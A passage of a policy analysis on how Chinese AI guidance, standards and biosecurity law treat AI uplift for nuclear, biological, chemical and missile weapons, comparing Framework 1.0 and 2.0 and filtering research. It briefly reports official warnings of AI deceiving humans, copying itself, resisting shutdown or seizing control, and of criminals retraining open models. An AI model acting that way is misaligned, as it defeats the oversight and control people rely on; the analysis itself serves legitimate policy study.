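# How Chinese official texts on AI and biosecurity treat the misuse of AI for weapons of mass destruction

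## The terms, the issuing bodies and the kinds of document

Chinese government bodies now warn that artificial intelligence could help someone obtain a nuclear, biological or chemical weapon. The warning appears in technical guidance for AI developers and in arms control papers for foreign readers. The underlying statutes, on biosecurity and export control, govern the pathogens, chemicals and equipment themselves. The texts differ in how specific they are and in how they frame the threat. A text has a terrorism framing if it presents the danger as extremists, terrorists or criminals obtaining a weapon, and responds with policing, content controls and limits on access. It has a proliferation framing if it presents the danger as the spread of weapons, or of the materials, technology and knowledge for them, and responds with treaties, export controls and the obligations of states.

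### Weapons, missiles and uplift

Weapons of mass destruction (WMD) are nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Western AI safety documents usually refer to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Chinese texts often leave out radiological weapons and add missiles. For example, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025, which is official technical guidance, has a single entry for nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) discusses that entry under the heading of CBRN, which is reasonable but obscures the difference between the two lists.

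Missiles are on the list as a means of delivery. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, which obliges all states to keep WMD from non-state actors, covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons "and their means of delivery", which it defines as missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems specially designed to carry them. Chinese export control uses a similar grouping. The State Council Information Office's white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) lists nuclear, biological, chemical and missile items among the controlled goods. The similarity suggests that the list in the AI guidance came from export control rather than from foreign AI companies.

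Uplift is the extra ability to make or use a weapon that a person gains from an AI system, beyond what they could get from other available means. A chatbot that repeats a school textbook gives a trained biologist no uplift, even if the subject is alarming, but a system that could find and correct a beginner's mistakes might give that beginner a good deal.

Something is dual-use if it has both civilian and weapons applications. Wang (2014), in *Efforts to Strengthen Biosafety and Biosecurity in China*, a personal essay by an arms control official at the Chinese foreign ministry, describes the resulting dilemma as how, and whether, to control equipment, materials and technologies that have legitimate uses but could also be used for weapons. Knowledge is harder to control than goods that customs officers can stop at a border. Language models learn from enormous collections of text, which include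 chemistry and biology useful for both medicine and weapons. Sheehan and Singer regard Framework 2.0 as perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that modern AI systems inevitably absorb dual-use knowledge in training.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from enemies), so translators have to choose between them. In the English title of a draft national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation, *Cybersecurity Technology: Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, "security" and "safety" both translate *anquan*.

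In December 2024 a group of large Chinese AI companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, translated in its English version as "AI safety and security". China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) cautions against assuming that the phrase has its Western meaning. It cites a standard for generative AI services from the spring of 2025, whose list of 31 risks begins with violations of "core socialist values", including the promotion of terrorism and extremism. Sample test questions, written partly by a body that helped draft the standard, treat academic research or public artwork as possible terrorism and extremism. The word "terrorism" in a Chinese AI text is therefore poor evidence of concern about weapons unless the text also mentions a weapon. Sheehan and Singer are more inclined to see Chinese thinking on catastrophic risks as developing, but they too hold that controlling political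 content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules.

*Shengwu anquan*, biological *anquan*, is just as broad. Article 2 of the *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), a statute from the National People's Congress, China's national legislature, applies the term to epidemics, biotechnology research, laboratories that handle pathogens, human genetic resources, invasive species, drug-resistant microbes, and bioterrorism and biological weapons. English distinguishes biosafety, the prevention of accidents, from biosecurity, the protection of pathogens and toxins against theft and deliberate misuse. Cao, in *China's evolving biosafety/biosecurity legislations*, uses both words and calls the statute the "Biosafety/Biosecurity Law". Chinese has a narrower term for biosecurity in this sense, *shengwu anbao*, which Wang contrasts with *shengwu anquan*. But according to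 the Jamestown Foundation's *China's New Biosecurity Law Gives Limited Insight into Government Priorities*, Chinese scientists understand *anbao* as a subcategory of *anquan*, not a separate field. An official who promises to strengthen *shengwu anquan* may have laboratory leaks, epidemics or attacks in mind, and only the surrounding text can show which.

Article 85 of the Biosecurity Law is more exact about attacks. Biological weapons are agents or toxins of types and in quantities that prevention, protection or other peaceful purposes do not require, and the term extends to the equipment for using them in hostilities. Bioterrorism is the intentional use of pathogens or toxins to endanger people, animals or plants and cause social panic, "so as to achieve certain political purpose". On that wording a poisoner who wants money or revenge is not a bioterrorist, whatever other law may apply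 to him. (The official English translation is of the 2020 text; NPC Observer's *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* records an amendment of April 2024.)

### Who issues the texts, and with what force

The National People's Congress's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) ranks the country's legal documents. Laws, passed by the Congress or its Standing Committee, rank above the administrative regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet. Below those are the rules of individual departments, which often carry the title "measures". Only a law can define a crime, including a weapons offence, and set its punishment, and the legislature may not delegate that power even temporarily. A department may not add to anyone's obligations without a basis in a law or in a regulation, decision or order of the State Council. According to NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023),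 binding departmental rules can come from ministries and commissions, other regulatory agencies directly under the State Council, and any other body that a national law names, a category the 2023 amendment made explicit.

The Legislation Law does not rank standards, white papers or pledges, so the table lists them roughly in order of how directly each kind of text can bind anyone.

| Kind of document | Who issues it | What it can show | What it cannot show |
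|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | What the state forbids and punishes | How often officials enforce it |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | How the government carries out a law | A new crime |
| Departmental measure | Ministries and other agencies with rule-making power | What a regulator demands of those it supervises | The priorities of other ministries |
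| Mandatory national standard | State Council departments propose and draft it | Technical requirements that firms must meet | Penalties, which come from statute |
| Recommended standard | For national standards, the market regulator and the Standardization Administration | What the authorities consider good practice | That firms follow it |
| Technical framework | TC260 and other technical bodies | Which risks official experts take seriously, and which standards may follow | A duty on anyone |
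| White paper | State Council Information Office | The government's public position | Priorities inside the government |
| Diplomatic initiative | Foreign ministry or national leaders | What China wants other states to accept | Practice at home |
| Voluntary code | Companies, scientists or their associations | What the signatories will promise in public | State policy, unless officials adopt it |

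Most of the AI texts come from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content, data and AI, and two bodies under it. TC260, the national standards committee on cybersecurity, drafts most of the technical standards for AI safety. CNCERT-CC is the national computer emergency centre. Sheehan and Singer report that TC260 and CNCERT-CC released Framework 2.0 under the CAC's guidance, with contributors from research laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. They judge its audience to be mainly domestic, which is a reason to give it more weight as evidence of official thinking than a paper for foreign governments, even though it is not binding.

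Guidance can easily become a standard. SAC/TC 260 released the first draft of its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) as a technical document in October 2023. According to the *Translation Snapshot* (2025) from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translates Chinese policy texts, the finished technical document followed in February 2024, a draft national standard in May 2024 and the final standard in April 2025. The standard took effect that November, a little over two years after the first draft.

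The National People's Congress' *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) requires firms to meet mandatory standards, while the state only "encourages" them to adopt recommended ones. The law calls for mandatory national standards where technical requirements safeguard national security or human life. Misuse of AI for WMD seems to qualify, so a decision to issue only a recommended standard for that risk would be informative. In practice the distinction is less clear, because a company must file a model with the CAC before launching it legally, and China Media Project describes the CAC's standards as the test the model has to pass. CSET's translators are more doubtful, writing in a note to the final text, CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are while Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

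Not all the texts are public. CSET found that the standards body often delays releasing full texts for months. By December 2025, CSET had still not seen the final versions of two April 2025 standards, one on data labelling and one on training data. Framework 2.0 proposes keeping sensitive weapons-related material out of training data, and a standard on training data is an obvious place for such a rule. The absence of a rule from the published texts is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that no such rule exists.

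Different officials handle weapons treaties. The white paper names seven members of the group that carries out China's duties on biological weapons: the ministries of foreign affairs, national defence, science and technology, public security, and agriculture and rural affairs, the National Health Commission and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The foreign ministry is the national contact point. The CAC is not named, though the list ends with "other institutions". The Biosecurity Law leaves the armed forces' activities to separate rules of the Central Military Commission, which commands the Chinese military, so civilian biosecurity rules are a poor guide to what the military may do.

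### The treaties and Resolution 1540

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons recognises five nuclear-weapon states, including China, and commits its other parties to forgo nuclear weapons. Its three pillars are disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful use of nuclear energy.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons. It has no verification body, and China wants a legally binding protocol with a verification mechanism.

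The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bans chemical weapons and their use, and requires states to destroy their stocks. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies compliance. According to the Chinese government, OPCW teams had made 701 on-site inspections in China by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites.

Those three treaties mainly govern what states do, while Resolution 1540 is aimed at non-state actors. Chatham House explains that the Security Council could impose binding rules under Chapter VII of the UN Charter because it had declared proliferation a threat to international peace. The resolution requires states to give no support to non-state actors that seek WMD, to prohibit them by law from making, acquiring or using such weapons, and to control the relevant materials through accounting, physical protection, border checks and export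 controls.

The terrorism and proliferation framings overlap in this resolution. Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, recounts that it began as a primarily counter-proliferation initiative, and that governments received it as law against terrorists acquiring WMD. Yet it doesn't rely on a definition of a terrorist. The ban it requires applies to all non-state actors, "in particular for terrorist purposes", and a non-state actor is any individual or entity not acting under a state's lawful authority. It therefore covers the poisoner whom the Biosecurity Law's definition of bioterrorism leaves out. Because keeping weapons from terrorists is a non-proliferation duty, a Chinese text that mentions terrorists may still have a proliferation framing. The remedy a text proposes is usually a better guide to its framing. Filters and access limits suggest a terrorism framing, while control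 lists and treaty obligations suggest a proliferation one, though many texts contain some of each.

The resolution's export control duty applies to "technology" only where treaties, multilateral arrangements or national control lists cover it. Open textbook knowledge inside a language model would mostly fall outside that duty, although the ban on attempting to make a weapon would still apply to a person who used the knowledge to try. The preamble also states that non-proliferation should not hamper cooperation for peaceful purposes, and that peaceful purposes should not be used as a cover for proliferation. Chinese diplomacy relies heavily on the first principle to argue that controls must not keep developing countries from civilian technology.

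### Six questions

"Specific" is a loose word, and a text can be specific about the weapon while leaving everything else vague. Six questions break it down.

1. Does the text name the weapon, or speak only of severe risks or misuse in general?
2. Does it name the actor, such as a terrorist group, a criminal or a state?
3. Does it say how AI would help, for example by making scattered knowledge easier to find?
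4. Does it prescribe a countermeasure?
5. Does it set a test or threshold, so that an outsider could tell whether a model has passed or failed?
6. Does it bind someone under penalty?

The fourth and fifth questions are easy to confuse. An instruction to remove dangerous material from training data is a countermeasure, but no developer can fail to meet it until someone specifies how much may remain or which questions a model must refuse. The answer to the sixth depends largely on the document's rank. A framework or a pledge cannot create a penalty, and even a State Council regulation cannot create a crime. A recommended standard is harder to classify, because it carries no penalty of its own but may determine whether the CAC lets a company launch its model.

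## The AI Safety Governance Framework on nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons

The AI Safety Governance Framework is not binding, but it probably goes further than any text from another Chinese official body in explaining how a language model might help someone obtain a weapon of mass destruction. Its two versions, published a year apart, give different explanations.

TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* on 9 September 2024, with its own English translation. The framework's stated purpose was to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese diplomatic proposal from 2023. Version 2.0 was released on 15 September 2025 at the main forum of China's Cybersecurity Week in Kunming, as Jiang reported in *New AI safety governance framework unveiled* (2025). According to the CAC's announcement, which appears in English in Geopolitechs' *China Releases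 Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, CNCERT-CC was the main organiser, although Version 2.0 is a TC260 technical document.

Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, describes version 1.0 as a governance "toolbox" and not a new hard law. The wording supports that description, since nearly every measure is something that developers, providers or users "should" do, and no clause sets a penalty.

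### The two entries compared

Framework 1.0 discusses weapons of mass destruction in one clause of an entry on the "misuse of dual-use items and technologies". In that clause, TC260 warned of AI "greatly reducing the capability requirements for non-experts" to design, synthesise, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The entry is one of 26 in the framework's list of risks. Roughly half of it covers these weapons, and the rest covers cyber weapons.

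Version 2.0 of the framework gives these weapons their own entry. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), an article in the state-run newspaper China Daily, includes a long extract from it. The table shows that extract beside the text of version 1.0. The last row relies on a quotation in Sheehan and Singer.

| | Framework 1.0 (2024) | Framework 2.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Title of the entry | Misuse of dual-use items and technologies | Loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons |
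| Who might obtain a weapon | Non-experts | Extremists or terrorists |
| What AI contributes | A much lower requirement for skill | Basic weapons knowledge from training data, plus retrieval tools |
| What the person might do | Design, synthesise, acquire and use weapons | Acquire know-how, and even design, manufacture, synthesise and use weapons |
| What is at stake | National, economic and public health security | Existing control regimes, and peace and security in all regions |
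| Rule on training data | Exclude sensitive data in high-risk fields such as these weapons | The same, in the same English words |

English versions of Framework 2.0 differ in wording. In Jiang's version, "extremists or terrorists" acquire "know-how", while in Sheehan and Singer's, "extremist groups and terrorists" acquire "knowledge". The sense is the same, but it would be unwise to draw conclusions from these versions about whether the drafters meant organised groups or individuals.

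Version 1.0 mentions non-experts, but the corresponding passage of 2.0 mentions extremists and terrorists instead. Version 1.0 already covered terrorism, but in separate entries from the one on weapons, and 2.0 brings the two subjects together. In 1.0, the entry just before the one on weapons groups terrorism with violence, gambling and drugs, as traditional crimes that AI might assist by teaching techniques or helping to hide the offence. A later entry, on cognitive warfare, mentions terrorist and extremist content as a kind of propaganda.

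### From a lack of skill to a motive

In version 1.0, a non-expert is anyone without the relevant training, whatever their aims. The term covers a terrorist recruit with no scientific background. It also covers an untrained poisoner who wants money or revenge, whom the Biosecurity Law's definition of bioterrorism leaves out. Version 2.0 categorizes people by their aims, which excludes the poisoner but includes a trained scientist who joins an extremist group, whom 1.0 left out. Neither category contains the other, so the new wording is not simply narrower.

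The change does matter for testing models. To test whether a model helps "non-experts", a developer could give some beginners the model and others only a search engine, then see whether the first group does better on a harmless stand-in task. This would measure uplift, though the entry does not use that word. A developer cannot run the same test with "extremists or terrorists", because it cannot recruit them and usually cannot recognise them among its users. That wording points towards screening users and filtering content, which Chinese regulators already expect of AI companies for political reasons.

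The framing of version 1.0 was closer to non-proliferation than the word "non-experts" would suggest. "Dual-use items and technologies" and "end use" (what a buyer will actually do with a product) are both export-control terms. TC260 asked for better tracing of the end use of AI systems, to prevent applications such as the manufacture of weapons of mass destruction. It also wanted anyone supplying AI models and algorithms abroad to comply with export controls. The same document lists other countries' export restrictions on chips, software and tools as a risk to China's AI industry. However, the harms in the 1.0 entry are mostly domestic ones, to national security, the economy and public health.

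The switch to terrorists may not mean much. According to Jiang, the preface to 2.0 attributes the update to advances "beyond expectation", in particular reasoning models and the open release of small, capable models. Those are reasons to revise a risk list, but they do not explain the change from non-experts to terrorists. In its summary of 1.0, Geopolitechs describes a warning about "malicious actors" gaining weapons knowledge, but that phrase does not occur in the 1.0 entry. Geopolitechs follows Chinese AI policy closely, and it evidently saw no great difference between a non-expert seeking a weapon and a malicious actor. The drafters may not have seen one either, and may have named terrorists simply because they are the most familiar threat.

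Neither version's passage mentions misuse by a state. A government that used AI to speed up a secret weapons programme would be a classic proliferation problem, and it would employ experts who are not terrorists.

### From a training set to a threat to peace

The entry in 2.0 is an argument in four steps, and they are not equally strong.

The Framework's argument begins with training data. Developers train models on broad collections of text, which may include foundational knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. This is hard to dispute, but it does not establish a danger on its own, since a model that only repeats what is in libraries gives users no added ability to make such weapons.

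The next item is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of documents, or the web, for material relevant to the user's question, and the model writes its answer using that material. The model can therefore use information that it never learned in training. Jiang's extract does not explain why this is worse than a person using a search engine. The likely reason is that a model can select, explain and correct what it finds. The closest point to this is in 1.0, which mentions the skill that a non-expert needs. A complete argument would need both the 2.0 passage's account of where the knowledge comes from and the 1.0 passage's account of what AI does for the person who receives it.

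The third and largest step in the argument is that, if nobody governs these capabilities effectively, extremists or terrorists could use them to gain know-how "and even" to design, manufacture, synthesise and use weapons. Turning know-how into a working weapon takes much more, including materials, equipment and practice, and the requirements differ greatly between weapons. A nuclear device, for example, needs fissile material, which a chatbot cannot supply. The entry covers all the weapons in one sentence and does not estimate how likely the outcome is. The step is sound enough as a statement of what might conceivably happen, but a developer could not use it to decide which of the weapons to worry about first.

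Last, the framework says that misusing AI for these weapons would undermine "existing control regimes" and raise risks to peace and security in every region. This shifts the passage from terrorism to proliferation. Control regimes are treaties, export controls and inspections, and a threat to international peace was also the ground for Resolution 1540. The reasoning seems to be that a shortage of expertise has always helped these regimes. That is a fair worry, though "undermining" may be too strong, since controls on materials and equipment would remain after the expertise had spread.

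The last step also makes the 2.0 entry hard to classify, because the actor fits a terrorism framing but the consequence is proliferation. The remedy is usually a better guide, and Sheehan and Singer report that the remedy in 2.0 is to leave certain data out of training, which is a form of content control. On balance, the entry has a terrorism framing, although it ends with a proliferation risk.

### Loss of control over knowledge

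The phrase "loss of control" in the title of the 2.0 entry can mislead, because in writing on AI safety it usually refers to an AI system that escapes human direction. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of the term in Chinese writing on AI. It explains that in ordinary Chinese, *shikong* ("loss of control") can mean that a thing stops working according to set rules or human wishes, or that people can no longer handle and manage it.

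The weapons entry belongs on the second side because it concerns a loss of control over "knowledge and capabilities", presumably by the authorities and companies that used to limit who had them. The AI system may be doing exactly what its user asks.

Framework 2.0 also deals with loss of control in the other sense, that of AI escaping human control. Jiang reports a new principle on trustworthy applications and preventing loss of control, and a warning that a future AI might copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humanity for control. He then discusses the weapons entry under the subheading "Preventing loss of control", right after a passage on runaway AI. A reader could easily confuse the two senses and conclude that the drafters feared an AI that builds weapons for itself.

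Runaway AI and weapons misuse need different remedies. Sheehan and Singer report that version 2.0 of the framework proposes circuit breakers and "one-click control" for runaway AI in extreme situations. Shutting down a model would not stop someone from using weapons information it had already given them, and a model without that information might still resist being shut down. A count of references to "loss of control" in Chinese AI documents would therefore be a better measure of concern about autonomous AI if it excluded the weapons entry.

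### Keeping weapons data out of training sets

The framework's description of the danger changed a good deal in the year between versions 1.0 and 2.0, but the measure most specific to weapons stayed the same. Under both, developers should select training data strictly to "ensure exclusion of sensitive data in high-risk fields", with nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons given as examples. The English that Sheehan and Singer quote from 2.0 matches the clause in 1.0, apart from a word they add in brackets.

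Version 1.0 closes with a table that matches each risk to its remedies. TC260 listed limits on services and the tracing of end use against the weapons risk, and listed the data rule only against two other risks, improper or poisoned training data and data leakage. The leakage entry suggests that the drafters may partly have been thinking more about keeping sensitive material from escaping through a model than about stopping the model from teaching amateurs. This is only a hint, because the table is coarse and lists several measures in a block. Sheehan and Singer present the rule in version 2.0 as one of the remedies for the weapons risk.

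The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 includes both the knowledge that a model picks up in training and retrieval in the risk it describes. A clean training set addresses only the first, so by the framework's own account it cannot be enough. A retrieval tool can still fetch a document that was never in the training set.

A second mismatch is that the danger begins with "foundational" knowledge, but the remedy removes "sensitive" data. Removing only secret or plainly weapons-related documents would leave the foundational knowledge in place. Removing that knowledge as well would take out much of basic chemistry and biology and make the model far less useful for medicine. It is probably sensible to remove the specialised material and accept that the basics will stay, but the clause gives no guidance on how to separate the two.

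Without that line, the clause sets out a countermeasure but provides no test. The risk grading introduced in Framework 2.0 does not provide one either, because none of its three factors (a system's level of intelligence, its application and its scale) measures the weapons knowledge a model contains. Framework 1.0 recommended registering AI systems above "a certain threshold" of computing and reasoning capacity, but gave no figure.

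### What experiments on filtering have found

Filtering training data works, within limits. The most direct test is *Deep Ignorance*, a study by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from groups including EleutherAI, a non-profit AI laboratory, and the UK AI Security Institute. It appeared in August 2025, a month before Framework 2.0. The researchers trained several language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data with text related to biological threats removed. To filter the data, they used a first pass that took little computing power to find suspect documents, then a more careful automatic check on those.

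The filtered models did much worse on questions that served as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge, with no visible loss in unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge through fine-tuning, which means further training on chosen text. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. Safeguards that developers add after the main training have typically failed within a few dozen steps, and by the researchers' comparison, filtering lasted more than ten times as long.

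This lends some support to the Chinese clause, which predates the study by 11 months. But when O'Brien and colleagues supplied the missing information alongside the question, as a search tool would, the filtered models could use it. Filtering had removed the knowledge but not the ability to understand it. This is the gap between the first and second steps of the reasoning in 2.0. The researchers concluded that filtering should be one of several layers of defence.

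The experiment also dealt only with biology, so it is not evidence about nuclear, chemical or missile knowledge. Its models had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading open-weight models from Chinese companies. The result may not hold at a hundred times that size, because a much larger model might be able to use the general science that remained to infer some of what the filter had removed.

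Under Framework 1.0, providers should also cut features that people might abuse and refuse services beyond a preset scope. They should monitor risks in real time, report safety incidents to the authorities and keep a contractual right to end a service when they detect misuse. If a company runs a model on its own servers, these measures could also cover retrieval, since the company can see both the question and the retrieved documents. The measures are general, though, and only the provision on tracing end use mentions weapons.

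### Models that anyone can download

Those layers depend on a provider that controls access to the model, which an open-weight model lacks. Its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter it. The developer cannot monitor what users ask, and a contractual right to end the service is of little use because users don't need the developer's service to run the model.

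Many of China's best-known models are open-weight, and Framework 1.0 favored openness. Under supply chain security, TC260 recommended making AI technologies publicly available on open-source terms. The closest the framework came to a warning was an entry on reuse, which noted that flaws in a foundation model would pass to models built on it.

By 2025 the drafters were more concerned about open models. According to Jiang, the preface to 2.0 lists the open release of efficient, lightweight models among the breakthroughs behind the revision, because they had made AI systems much easier to deploy. Sheehan and Singer call 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights, and quote its warning that open-source foundation models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". In response, the framework proposes strengthening the assessment of how security flaws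 spread from foundation and open-source models, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. Their criticism is justified, because an assessment that looks for defects passed on by accident does not address criminals who retrain a model on purpose.

The data rule is the more promising answer here because it is the only measure in either version that would stay with a model after release. O'Brien and colleagues measured resistance to fine-tuning, which includes this kind of malicious retraining. Sheehan and Singer report no link between the data rule and such retraining in the framework, which mentions criminals when it discusses open models and terrorists when it discusses weapons. Even if the framework made that link, the protection would be incomplete, because anyone who downloads a filtered model can attach their own retrieval tool without any company seeing it.

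### How experts have read it, and what has followed

Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who specialises in cybersecurity, wrote one of the expert explainers that accompanied version 2.0 of the framework. In the passage that Sheehan and Singer translate, he counts extreme risks among the most important updates in version 2.0. He says it brought existential risks into policy considerations, and gives as examples the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and AI that evolves uncontrollable behaviour.

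Hong's comment is useful evidence that a Chinese specialist takes the weapons entry seriously, but it overstates how much is new in 2.0. Version 1.0 already covered both of his examples, since it listed AI seizing control from humans as a future risk. Pairing the examples also tends to merge the two kinds of lost control. His phrase about developing weapons does not specify who would develop them, and it omits the terrorists, who are the most obvious change from 1.0 to 2.0.

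Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory took a similarly broad view of the framework in a commentary on the CAC's website. According to Jiang, Wang saw its aim as protecting national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. A commentary on the regulator's own site is unlikely to play down the regulator's work, but its publication there suggests that the CAC was content for readers to understand the framework in those terms.

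Sheehan and Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington, are more measured. They treat the framework as a useful data point on what China's AI policy community thinks, and as a possible preview of standards and regulations. They see its attention to weapons, open models and loss of human control as an attempt to consider large-scale risks before they materialize. They leave open how the Communist Party would rank the nearly thirty risks in the document, since the drafters could easily add a risk to the list.

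In January 2025, four months after Framework 1.0, TC260 issued a draft plan of the technical standards needed to implement it. The finished standards that Sheehan and Singer mention from the following months cover the labelling of AI-generated content. Ten days after Framework 2.0 came out, TC260 invited organisations to help write a risk-grading standard, which SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes as a method for classifying and grading AI applications. Neither the labelling standards nor the risk-grading standard is about weapons knowledge. This may reflect what is easy to standardise as much as what officials care about, because it is easy to check whether a video has a label, while nobody has yet defined a training set free of sensitive weapons data.

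Geopolitechs expects the CAC to keep updating the framework every year, and both versions so far appeared during Cybersecurity Week in September. On that timetable, a third version would have been due in September 2026. Anyone relying on the wording of 2.0 would need to check for a newer version. The first things to compare would be whom the weapons entry names and whether the rule on training data now includes a definition.

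## Rules and technical standards for AI services

China has not turned its warning about weapons of mass destruction into a duty for AI companies. The main rules and standards for generative AI services ban the promotion of terrorism and many other kinds of content, but their public texts in force today do not mention nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. One sentence in a technical document from February 2024 came closest to a weapons duty, but the drafters left that sentence out of the national standard that followed.

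### What the binding rules forbid

The CAC and six other bodies, including the Ministry of Public Security, issued the Interim Measures for generative AI services in July 2023. As departmental measures, they bind companies. They do not mention weapons, but Article 4 forbids content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security, promotes terrorism, extremism or ethnic hatred, or spreads violence, obscenity or false information. Providers must also protect personal data, ensure accuracy and respect intellectual property, according to Business Standard.

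The Measures also give the technical standards much of their practical force. As SESEC's *China’s Latest Progress on National Standards for Generative AI Security* explains, Article 17 calls for a security assessment, which providers that file with the regulator must carry out according to TC260's basic requirements before submitting a report. This duty applies to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which are also the main target of the national standard. That clearly includes a popular chatbot but probably not a specialised biology model used inside a research institute, even if the biology model contains far more knowledge relevant to weapons.

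The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, ranks above the Measures but adds little here. According to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #23*, its new AI provision is mainly a policy signal that creates no binding obligations for AI developers and addresses no specific AI risks. An older, more relevant provision forbids publishing information online about making or selling prohibited or controlled items, which would plausibly include weapons materials. But the legislature wrote it with websites and chat groups in mind, and it is debatable whether a chatbot "publishes" an answer that only one user sees.

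| Text | Date | Harms named | Weapons named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures | July 2023 | Political content, terrorism, extremism, violence, obscenity, false information and others | None |
| Basic requirements, draft | October 2023 | 31 listed risks, including the promotion of terrorism | None |
| Basic requirements, finished | February 2024 | 31 listed risks, plus some long-term risks | Biological and chemical, outside the list |
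| Training-data standard, draft | April 2024 | 29 of the 31 risks | None |
| National standard, draft | May 2024 | 31 listed risks | None |
| National standard GB/T 45654-2025 | April 2025 | 31 listed risks | None |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | In force January 2026 | Cyberattacks, terrorism, extremism, other illegal content | None |

### The sentence on biological and chemical weapons

The October 2023 draft of the basic requirements did not mention weapons. In the final version, released on 29 February 2024, SAC/TC 260 added a sentence to the general provisions telling providers to pay close attention to long-term risks. Providers were to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on security risks such as the use of generative AI to "write malware or create biological or chemical weapons".

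This sentence came six months before Framework 1.0, so it is an early sign of official concern. It names biological and chemical weapons but not nuclear weapons or missiles. It lists them alongside malware and self-copying AI, which is closer to how Western AI companies list their risks than to the export-control list that the framework later used. It does not name an actor or explain how AI would help, so it frames the risk as neither terrorism nor proliferation. It calls for paying attention, which is a very weak countermeasure.

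SAC/TC 260's October draft required providers to assess themselves against every provision. The February version limited the assessment to Chapters 5 to 8, which excluded the sentence on weapons in Chapter 4. A company could therefore have ignored that sentence and still reported that it fully met the requirements.

The State Administration for Market Regulation's draft national standard of May 2024, which followed within three months, omits the sentence. The draft's overview covers the issues that generative AI services "currently face" and gives cybersecurity, data security and personal information as examples. The final standard, GB/T 45654-2025, does not restore the sentence.

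Neither text gives a reason. One plausible explanation is that a national standard needs provisions an assessor can check, and nobody can check whether a company is paying close attention. Alternatively, the drafters may have seen weapons as a problem for later, as the word "currently" suggests. It is less likely that TC260 lost interest, because it included a clause on weapons in Framework 1.0 only four months after the draft. Still, the warning had moved from a document tied to the filing of models to one that was not.

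### The training-data standard

The State Administration for Market Regulation's April 2024 draft of the training-data standard does not require companies to exclude weapons data. The general risks it lists are data leakage, theft and poisoning (the planting of harmful data). Its list of prohibited content includes the promotion of terrorism. The list covers 29 of the 31 risks in the basic requirements, leaving out the two on unreliable answers in specialised services.

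Providers must look for this content with keywords, automated classifiers and manual checks, and then take measures such as filtering to make the model less likely to reproduce it. In a manual check of 4,000 items, at least 96% must be free of the listed risks, which allows up to 160 bad items. In a larger sample checked by software, at least 98% must be free of them. The manual threshold may be tolerable for insults or pornography, but it is poorly suited to weapons knowledge, because one detailed document could do more harm than thousands of offensive ones.

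The draft predates Framework 1.0, but the final version dates from April 2025, after the framework, so the drafters could have added a weapons clause. CSET could not find a public copy of the final version. However, the companion standard probably does not contain such a clause, because TC260 also produced GB/T 45654-2025, finished in the same month, and its data-filtering rules cover only "illegal and unhealthy information", defined mainly by the same 29 risks.

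### A weapons question in the compliance test

If a user asks a chatbot outright for help making a biological weapon and gives no reason, the outcome under GB/T 45654-2025 depends first on which heading the request falls under.

The 31 risks are in five groups: eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", nine kinds of discrimination, five commercial violations, seven violations of other people's rights and two kinds of unreliable answer. The core-values group includes the promotion of terrorism or extremism, but this user is not promoting anything and has not mentioned a cause. "Endangering national security" might fit, but the best fit is probably the group's last item, other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations. A reviewer might instead choose "endangerment of the physical or mental health of another", from the group on other people's rights. The choice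 matters because the minimum quotas for keywords and refusal questions apply only to the core-values and discrimination groups.

The State Administration for Market Regulation sets out the following checks. The main numbers have not changed since the first draft of October 2023.

| Check | Minimum size | Pass mark | Would it cover the request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual check of training data | 4,000 items for each type of data, such as text or images | 96% free of listed risks | Only indirectly, if reviewers count weapons material as illegal |
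| Software check of training data | 10% of the data | 98% free of listed risks | Only indirectly, if the keywords or classifier cover such material |
| Keyword library | 10,000 terms, with 200 per core-values risk and 100 per discrimination risk | None; weekly updates | If the provider has listed a term that the user types |
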